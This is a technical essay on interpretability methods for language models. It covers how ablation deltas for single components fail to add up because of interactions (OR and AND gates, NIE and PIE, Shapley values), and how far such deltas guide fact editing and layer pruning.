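| Share of name movers' output removed | Logit difference | Further drop from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 0.090 |
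| 100% | 2.357 | 0.104 |

Each step adds 0.014 or 0.015, so the response is very nearly linear, with no sign of a threshold, although the paper presents these figures as graded recruitment. The backups also have some effect before anything is removed. The shape of the response is therefore consistent with the proposed law, although the experiment measures a backup's contribution by ablation rather than by swapping in a partner's value.

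However, a straight line doesn't rule out a dormant backup. In the constructed model above, ablating the backup lowers the output by 1 − q. If q is the dose, this is also a straight line, with an "own" value of 1 and a slope of −1. The two terms cancel in the intact model, where q is 1, so the backup looks irrelevant there. A perfectly dormant backup is therefore a counterweight whose own contribution equals its opposition in the intact model.

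"Opposition" refers to the negative slope, which a component can have while supporting the answer overall. The eight IOI backups, for example, add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, while the Mistral neuron opposes the verdict there. Both contribute more when the upstream signal weakens, but only the neuron does so by reducing its opposition in the everyday sense.

The graded experiments favour a proportional response over a switch in both the IOI circuit and the true-or-false task. They give less reason to drop the word "backup" for heads that copy the right name and copy it more when the name movers fail. The evidence for the law in the four larger models comes from one task, measured at one token. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds for other tasks, especially those that require a longer answer.

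## Why the differences for single components do not add up

Suppose a network's output depends on two components, A and B. Each has the value 1, and ablating a component sets its value to 0. If the output is 1 whenever at least one component is 1 (an OR gate), ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the output by 1. If the output is 1 only when both components are 1 (an AND gate), ablating either one lowers the output by 1, and ablating the other as well makes no further difference.

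| Network | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In an ordinary sweep, neither component of the OR gate would seem to matter, and each component of the AND gate would seem responsible for the whole output. The single drops (a drop is a delta with its sign reversed) add up to the joint drop only in the third network, where the components' effects are additive.

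Heimersheim and Nanda use the gates to explain why noising and denoising give different results. Noising one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and denoising one at a time does the reverse. They also note that both gates have counterparts in transformers. A head that depends on an earlier head's output forms something like an AND gate with it, and a head with a backup forms something like an OR gate with that backup.

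### The interaction inside a single delta

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the problem arises even when an experimenter ablates only one component, because the rest of the model plays the part of the second. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input and M(a) the component's output on a. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the model's score on the clean input when the component has its corrupted value. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

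NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Some authors call the second quantity the natural indirect effect. "Pure" means that everything bypassing the component keeps its corrupted value. Later components can still respond to the restored output, so the PIE is not a direct effect.

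The two measures differ by the interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

so that NIE = PIE + INT. In the gates, let A be the component and B the rest of the model, with both equal to 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Network | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
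| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A positive INT means the component raises the score more when the rest of the model is processing the clean input. A negative INT means it raises the score less, for example when another part of the model can have the same effect.

### When the interaction is small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the size of INT depends on the product of three factors: how far changing the input moves the component's output, how far it moves the rest of the residual stream at that point, and how strongly the function from the stream to the output score curves between the runs. If that function is linear between the runs, INT is zero however much the two prompts differ.

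Suppose the later layers square the number they receive. Changing from the corrupted to the clean input raises the component's contribution from 0 to 1 and the rest of the stream from 0 to 2. INT is then 3² − 1² − 2² + 0² = 4. If the component's contribution rises only to 0.5, INT is 2.5² − 0.5² − 2² + 0² = 2. If the later layers double the number instead of squaring it, INT is 6 − 2 − 4 + 0 = 0.

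The output measure is the last part of this function, and it can create an interaction by itself. Suppose two components each add 2.0 to the logit difference between the only two possible answers, and nothing else contributes. Ablating one lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and ablating both lowers it by 4.0, so there is no interaction in logits. But the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.98 to 0.88 when one is ablated and to 0.50 when both are. The single drops of 0.10 each sum to 0.20, while the joint drop is 0.48. This gap looks like partial redundancy but comes entirely from the softmax. Researchers who find an interaction in probability or accuracy should therefore check it in logits before calling one component a backup for another.

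To see how much interactions matter in practice, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings. These are the rank correlations for GPT-2 small:

| Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
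| Completing a later year, with the starting year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names with no repetition | 0.509 |

The rankings agree best when the two prompts are nearly identical, as the curvature result predicts. The two rankings agreed still less on the last two tasks when the researchers tested larger models. GPT-2 XL had a correlation of only 0.10 on the year task, and GPT-2 medium had one of 0.15 on IOI with unrelated names. A correlation over all heads gives the many heads with almost no effect as much weight as the few that matter, so a low value alone doesn't prove that the measures disagree about the important heads. The results for individual heads show that the measures do disagree about important heads for IOI in GPT-2 small.

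Choosing very similar prompts reduces the interactions but can also hide components. With swapped names, noising would rank all four induction heads of the IOI circuit (heads that help to detect the repeated name) outside the top 26. With three unrelated names, one of these heads ranks second. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so it differs less from the original in what these heads detect.

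Interactions are also rare in some of the models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. The tool Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, so the transformer's true circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in separate directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it uses, so effects usually add. A method's success on these programs is therefore weak evidence that it works on a trained language model, where effects often do not add.

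### Each measure misranks different heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The heads are ranked from 1 (helps the correct answer most) to 144 (hurts it most).

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 | 1 | 12 |
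| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.82 | −0.44 | +0.38 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.48 | −0.37 | +0.11 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | Steers name movers away from "John" | −0.02 | +1.24 | +1.21 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.02 | +1.06 | +1.08 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Detects the repeated name | 0.00 | +0.54 | +0.54 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Works against the correct name | −1.61 | +0.37 | −1.25 | 144 | 144 |

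Noising understates the importance of the name movers. Head 9.9 has by far the largest PIE, but a negative interaction cancels most of it. Noising head 9.6 raises the logit difference, so ranking heads by signed NIE would put this head, one of the three main name movers, among the three most harmful in the model. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4 and 12 by PIE but between 15 and 128 by NIE.

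Subtracting INT and ranking the heads by PIE misses most of the early part of the circuit. The nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on the information needed to detect it are all in the top 26 by NIE. By PIE they rank between 19 and 139, and only head 5.5 stays in the top 26. Denoising restores one of these heads in a run where the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Even if the restored signal reaches the name movers, they have only three other names to copy, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly changes. Restoring one of these heads is like turning on one input of an AND gate while the other is off.

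The PIE also varies a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its mean. With 1,000 pairs the means are precise, but they poorly predict a head's effect on any one prompt.

### From single components to sets

When an experimenter ablates a set of components, the joint drop equals the sum of the single drops plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and every larger group in the set. For a pair, the term is

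xINT(A, B) = Y(A ablated) + Y(B ablated) − Y(both ablated) − Y(neither ablated)

xINT is +1 for the OR gate and −1 for the AND gate, the opposite of INT. The sign flips because xINT measures how A's effect changes when B is removed, whereas INT measures how it changes when the rest of the model is restored. The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the number of components, from four for three components to about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

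These terms can outweigh the single effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 circuit heads, the 118 other heads, and all 144 together.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If the effects of ablating the circuit and ablating the other heads were additive, the joint drop in logit difference would be 6.19. The actual drop was about 2.5 smaller, so the interaction is about −2.5. Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

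When every head's output comes from a prompt with neither name in it, the model has little information favouring "Mary" or "John", so the logit difference should be close to zero. When only the circuit's outputs are replaced, the remaining heads still process the original names and push the model towards the wrong one. If the intact model's mean logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, the drop of 3.68 from replacing every head leaves it near zero, while the drop of 4.75 from replacing only the circuit makes it negative, in favour of "John".

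### Joint ablations and pairwise tests

The simplest remedy is to ablate a suspected group together and compare the joint drop with the sum of the single drops, which takes one more run per prompt. In the year task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so the single drops understate how much the two matter together. Joint ablation also revealed the compounding among MambaVision's attention mixers, and conditional co-ablation applies the same idea to a whole sweep.

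Unlike a component's own INT, pairwise tests can also show which parts of the model the component interacts with. In the IOI circuit, four heads, including 8.6, steer the name movers, and nine earlier heads supply those four with information about the repeated name. All 36 pairs between the two groups have negative terms, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected if the steering heads depend on the earlier ones.

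The steering heads also have positive terms with 10.7 and 11.10, the heads that work against the correct name, but the heads in each pair aren't backups for each other. Ablating 8.6 halves the harm done by 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62, because 10.7 also relies on the steering signal. The analogy with OR and AND gates is reliable only when both components push the output in the same direction.

A negative INT doesn't show which component, if any, a head is backing up. The backup heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers, but their effects barely change when all three name movers are ablated. The effect of 10.2 does grow, from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 changes from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Across all eight documented backup heads, the effect grows by 0.13 on average, and 10.2 and 11.2 account for about four fifths of the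 growth.

Testing all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 joint ablations per prompt, on top of the 144 single ones, and can still miss redundancy among three or more components. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the output, ablating one or two of them changes nothing. The drops from single ablations and the pairwise terms are then all zero, and only the three-way term, which is 1, reveals the redundancy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, avoid searching through combinations by running noising and denoising side by side. They work with edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. They classify edges found only by noising as parts of AND gates, edges found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and edges found by both as additive.

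To check the labels on the IOI task, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing two AND edges increased the divergence about as much as removing one, while removing two additive edges increased it significantly more than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but the selection almost guarantees that, since noising had not picked those edges, so the removals of two edges are more informative. The OR edges into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same role in the IOI circuit, and the AND edges typically came from heads with different roles, which supports the interpretation.

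The labels depend on how many edges each procedure can select. If noising selects many more edges than denoising, some additive edges will appear only in the noising list and be mistaken for AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two lists about equally long, which is practical but doesn't guarantee that every label is correct.

Another way to avoid testing every combination is to sample some at random and fit a model to the results. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mask random subsets, train decision trees to predict the output from the subset, and use the trees to identify the strongest interactions. The method relies on the observation that, when a language model's inputs are masked, a strong interaction among several parts usually comes with strong interactions among fewer of them. This pattern could fail for a redundancy that appears only when three components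 are missing. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues also applied the method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that interactions within a layer became more important in deeper layers.

Some purposes don't require interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* fits a purely additive model to find the five heads that matter most for school mathematics problems. With 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the model did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations over 96 heads. ProxySPEX had ten times as many evaluations in its original experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that the additive model is better in general. It does suggest that additive scores can be good enough for finding a few heads with large effects, which is much easier than dividing the credit among them.

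### Shapley values

Shapley values, from game theory, divide a joint effect among components so that the shares add up. The experimenter removes the components one after another in some order, notes how much the score drops at each step, and repeats this for every possible order. The Shapley value of component i is its average drop:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [score just before removing i − score just after]

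In the OR gate, removing A first costs 0 and removing it second costs 1, so its value is 0.5. In the AND gate, removing A first costs 1 and removing it second costs 0, which again gives 0.5. B gets the same value in both, and the two values sum to the joint drop of 1. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four properties that only this method of division has together:

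- the values sum to the total
- components that contribute equally to every combination get equal values
- a component that never changes the score gets zero
- the values for the sum of two scores are the sums of the values for each score

The same calculation applies to groups. Removing the IOI heads causes a drop of 4.75 if they are removed first and 2.24 (3.68 − 1.44) if the other heads have already been removed, an average of about 3.50. Removing the other heads causes a drop of 1.44 if they are removed first and −1.07 (3.68 − 4.75) if the IOI heads have already been removed, an average of about 0.18. The two averages add up to the joint drop of 3.68.

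Computing exact values requires the score for every combination of components, which is easy to get for a very small set. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the effect of a single attention head among its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. These three parts have only 2³ = 8 combinations of clean and corrupted activations. Doing the same for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit would take about 67 million runs per prompt.

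Researchers therefore sample orders at random. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, did this for image classifiers, using an algorithm that focuses the sampling on finding the units with the largest values. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) approximates the values of attention heads on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Dixit and colleagues estimated values for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B on arithmetic, language identification and questions about capital cities. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one large GPU, even though they had reduced the precision of the weights for speed. With 256 removals per order, they had to run up to 256,000 ablated versions of the model, compared with 256 for a single-component sweep.

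A Shapley value also doesn't show why a component matters, since A gets 0.5 whether it is redundant with B or useless without B. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values can't reveal such dependencies. Because a Shapley value is an average, it can hide opposite effects. The IOI heads outside the circuit have a value of 0.18, which combines a drop of 1.44 with a rise of about the same order of magnitude.

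*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting three numbers for each component instead of one. They are calculated by adding the component back to every possible combination of the other components and measuring how much the prediction improves each time. The smallest improvement is the component's unique contribution. Its redundancy is the improvement it makes on its own minus the smallest improvement, and its synergy is the largest improvement minus the improvement it makes on its own.

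| Network | Shapley value of A | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The profile separates the two gates, but it also needs every context. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. A sample of contexts may miss the worst one, which makes the unique contribution look too large. The smallest and largest of many noisy estimates also tend to be too extreme, so the method needs precise measurements.

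The shares also depend on how the researcher groups the components. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that several tokens can count as one player, present or absent together, and the heads of a layer can be grouped in the same way. Suppose again that any one of three heads is enough to produce the output. Each head has a Shapley value of 1/3, so two heads in the same layer total 2/3. If the researcher treats that layer as one player and the third head as another, each player gets 1/2. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) traces such conflicts to the way Shapley values split every interaction evenly among its members, since changing the grouping changes the number of members.

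### When a component "accounts for 40%" of a behaviour

When the effect of ablating a group of heads depends strongly on which other heads are present, the group has no single correct share of the total effect. For IOI, ablating the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, which is 39% of the drop from ablating all 144 heads. Their share is −29% if the circuit is ablated first, and 5% by Shapley value. The circuit's share is 129% if it is ablated first, 61% if it is ablated last and 95% by Shapley value.

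A claim that a component accounts for 40% of an effect is defensible when the order of ablation hardly matters. The experimenter first has to define the whole effect, for example as the drop from ablating a named set of heads. Ablating the component should then cause about 40% of that drop, whether the rest of the set is intact or already ablated. Measuring the drop when the rest is already ablated takes two runs per prompt, one with the whole set ablated and one with everything in the set ablated except the component. Repeating the measurement with a few random subsets of the rest ablated helps detect interactions that happen to vanish in the first two cases. If all these figures agree, the Shapley share will be close to 40% too, so there is no need to compute it. The claim still holds only for the prompts, replacement value and output measure used, because changing any of them can change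 the interactions.

If the figures disagree, a narrower statement may still be true, such as "Ablating this head alone lowers the mean logit difference by 40%." This describes one experiment and doesn't imply that other components supply the remaining 60%. It is more informative to report the drop from ablating a component both with the others present and with them absent, because the two numbers show whether the component is mostly redundant or mostly dependent on the others. If shares must sum to 100%, Shapley shares are a reasonable choice, provided the report names the components that share the credit and says that splitting interactions evenly is a convention.

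## Using the differences to decide what to edit or remove

Many researchers run a sweep because they plan to change the model, perhaps to correct a stored fact or to delete layers so that it runs faster. The result of that change then provides an independent check on the deltas. If deltas identify the right components to change, edits should work best where the deltas are largest, and deleting the components with the smallest deltas should do little harm.

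### Editing facts where they seem to be stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found almost no support for the first prediction in GPT-J. They studied ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP. Its developers had chosen layer 6 with the help of causal tracing. This method, the kind of denoising that Zhang and Nanda later examined, restores clean MLP outputs in a run with a noised subject. Averaged over many facts, restoring these outputs had the largest effects in the early layers.

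Edits at layer 6 do work well on average, but two averages can agree even if tracing is no guide to any particular fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured each fact's tracing effect at each layer as a restored fraction. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, such as Sweden for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and repeated the edit at nine different layers. With p for the probability of the false answer, the score for an edit was

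rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores each predictor explains.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

These figures alone would be weak evidence, because ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Scores therefore varied little between facts, which left little for tracing to explain, and most of the 0.947 probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest.

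In further experiments that were more likely to show a relation between tracing and editing, Hase and colleagues combined four editing methods with five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relation was strongest when the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noised prompt, which is almost what tracing does. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results. The researchers reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, and when they set representations to zero instead of tracing, which is closer to an ablation sweep.

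Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up gradually in the residual stream, and that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This would explain why ROME can change a fact at layer 6 even if tracing locates it in layers 16–20. They did not test this hypothesis, and they point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. This is a difficulty for the hypothesis because it suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

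*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) concludes that tracing estimates where the model carries a fact during a run, not where changing the weights will have the desired effect. Tracing was still useful for choosing the token position, because it highlighted the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

The evidence is old and covers only short factual prompts in models of up to 6 billion parameters. The main experiments also added random noise and measured tracing effects as changes in probability, and Zhang and Nanda later showed that both choices can change where a fact seems to be located. A better measure might predict somewhat better which edits will work, but someone would need to show this before relying on it.

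### One sweep or many

A sweep comes closer to measuring the effect of removing a component than the effect of editing it. If the ablation skips a layer, the ablated model is the model with that layer deleted, so its score is the score the model would have after the removal. The effect of removing several layers is harder to predict, because removing one component can change the effects of the others.

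In one-shot removal, the experimenter runs one sweep on the intact model and deletes all the layers whose removal did the least harm. In iterative removal, the experimenter deletes only the least harmful layer, sweeps the remaining layers again and repeats. "Least harm" takes the sign of the delta into account, so a layer whose ablation raises accuracy is the first to go. To remove k of N layers, the number of ablated models to test is

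one-shot: N

iterative: N + (N − 1) + … + (N − k + 1) = kN − k(k − 1)/2

Removing 8 of 32 layers takes 32 tests if each layer is tested once, and 228 if the remaining layers are retested after each deletion. Each test runs over the whole set of prompts. Testing every possible set of eight layers would take about 10.5 million tests. After each deletion, the reduced model becomes the baseline for the next sweep, and the experimenter already has its score from the previous sweep.

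*One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) uses the same terms for pruning schedules that retrain the network after each round of removal, which takes more compute. The comparisons below involve no retraining unless stated.

### Deleting a quarter of the layers

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, ranked layers by how much accuracy the model lost when each was removed. They then deleted 8 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The model's accuracy on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, was 0.22 after one-shot removal and 0.44 after iterative removal.

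Removing layer 23 from the intact model raised accuracy by about 25%, and several other layers also seemed harmful. Once layer 23 was gone, some of these became neutral or useful. A ranking from a single sweep would still favour deleting them, because it is based on measurements taken with layer 23 present.

The Mistral scores come from the same data that guided the removal. This favours the iterative method, which fitted its choices to those data eight times. In a second experiment, Hinostroza and colleagues avoided this problem by using training questions to rank the layers and test questions to score the result. They removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B separately for each of eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

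| Benchmark | Intact | One-shot | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 53.2 | 42.2 | 49.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| BoolQ | 82.0 | 52.2 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 74.5 | 71.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.8 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| PIQA | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| WinoGrande | 73.6 | 66.9 | 73.8 |
| MMLU | 65.1 | 53.2 | 63.0 |
| Mean | 70.0 | 60.6 | 67.5 |

Iterative removal lowers scores by 2.5 points on average, and one-shot removal lowers them by 9.4. More than half of this 6.9-point gap comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the one-shot model is close to guessing. Without BoolQ, the gap is 3.3 points. One-shot removal does better on three benchmarks, but by more than half a point only on HellaSwag. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag's training and test questions may differ. They also note that the iterative method is greedy. It takes the best next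 step each time without revisiting earlier ones, so it can miss a better set of layers.

Researchers can also rank layers by cosine similarity, which measures how much each layer changes the direction of the vectors passing through it. This requires no ablation and only one run per prompt. One-shot removal based on this score gives a mean accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 60.6% for the ablation sweep. On these benchmarks, measuring the deltas helped mainly when the researchers repeated the sweep. Repeating it took an average of 4.6 hours on one GPU, compared with about nine minutes for iterative removal based on cosine similarity.

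Hinostroza and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which one-shot removal did as well as iterative removal or better. One of them ranked layers by cosine similarity. Those scores barely change as layers are removed, so repeating the ranking could hardly have helped. *Prune&Comp* (2025) points out that in iterative removal, each deletion damages the model used for the next sweep, and proposes compensating for the damage before measuring again.

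### A layer can be safe to remove on one dataset only

A small delta on one set of prompts does not make a layer safe to remove in general. Removing layer 14 of OLMo, another language model, lowers accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct but only about 1% on a set of programming instructions. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose which of Llama's layers to remove using PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the reduced model scored 79.1% on PIQA but 27.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Choosing layers with a sample of training questions from all eight benchmarks gave one reduced model an average of 65.0%. Choosing them with general web text lowered the average to 50.2%, well below the 59.7% from choosing layers by cosine similarity on the same text.

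Retraining can make the choice of which layers to remove matter less. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced Llama models on each benchmark and rescaled accuracy so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With a quarter of the layers removed, the score was 60.5 for layers chosen by iterative ablation and 59.6 for layers chosen by cosine similarity, and even random choices were competitive. With half removed, the scores were 42.2 for ablation, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random choices. The researchers used the test questions to decide when to stop training, so all the scores are somewhat too high. The differences still suggest that careful ranking matters more when more layers are removed.

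### Replacing layers instead of deleting them

*Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* compares one ranking with repeated rankings for replacing layers instead of deleting them. It starts with a small model trained to imitate a larger one, in which each layer stands for one or more layers of the large model. Replacing the small model's layers with the originals, one at a time, produces models of intermediate size. A good replacement brings the predictions closer to those of the large model.

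The paper's iterative method, KLPatch, tries every remaining replacement, keeps the one that gives the lowest KL divergence from the large model, and repeats. The non-iterative version, KLInitial, tries each replacement once in the original small model and uses the resulting ranking throughout. For the 19 layers of the small Qwen models, KLPatch requires 190 tests and KLInitial requires 19.

The two methods would choose the same order if the effects were additive. Let K(A) be the divergence after replacing the set of layers A, and suppose that replacing layer i always lowers it by the same amount g(i):

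K(A) = K(no replacements) − Σ g(i), summed over the layers in A

If the blocks are also of equal size, repeating the sweep does not change the ranking. A difference in performance between one sweep and repeated sweeps therefore means that the effects are not additive.

In the paper's curves, the two methods perform about equally on multiple-choice tasks and perplexity while few layers have been replaced, and KLPatch does as well or better once more have been replaced. On tasks that require written answers, KLPatch does better at most sizes. The methods perform similarly at the start partly because both make the same first replacement.

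The paper also compares KLPatch with orders that need no sweep. The score is a normalised area under the curve of multiple-choice accuracy against model size, so higher is better.

| Model | KLPatch | Last layer to first | First layer to last | Mean of 200 random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.533 | 0.462 | 0.441 | 0.409 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.571 | 0.495 | 0.464 | 0.447 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.379 | 0.261 | 0.410 | 0.209 |

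KLPatch is clearly better than a typical random order, but on Pythia it does worse than working from the first layer to the last. On Llama-3.2-3B, it did much worse than that order until the researchers made it start with the first layer. The best order also depends on the measure. For both Qwen models, working from the last layer to the first gave better perplexity than KLPatch but lower accuracy.

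More searching didn't reliably help. Keeping two or three candidate orders open at each step lowered the Qwen3-8B score from 0.571 to 0.505. According to the paper, extra search sometimes overfits the small set of 64 text samples used to measure the divergence.

### When to try the change itself

A delta can be enough to decide whether to remove a single component if the ablation matches the planned removal and the prompts represent the model's intended use. For example, a mean-ablation delta predicts the effect of removing a component only if the final model replaces the component with a constant equal to its average output.

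A sweep can suggest several components to remove, but the experimenter still has to remove them together and test the result, because a component with a small delta may be a backup for another one on the list. The test needs new prompts from every intended use and a few random sets of the same size for comparison. Each set takes one evaluation, which is little work compared with a sweep over 32 layers. If the plan includes retraining, the experimenter should compare the sets after it.

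Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the fact's own tracing effect did. This suggests trying the edit at several layers on a sample of facts, then using the best layer for the rest. The trial should also include paraphrased prompts and questions about similar subjects, because a high rewrite score shows only that the answer to the edited prompt has changed.
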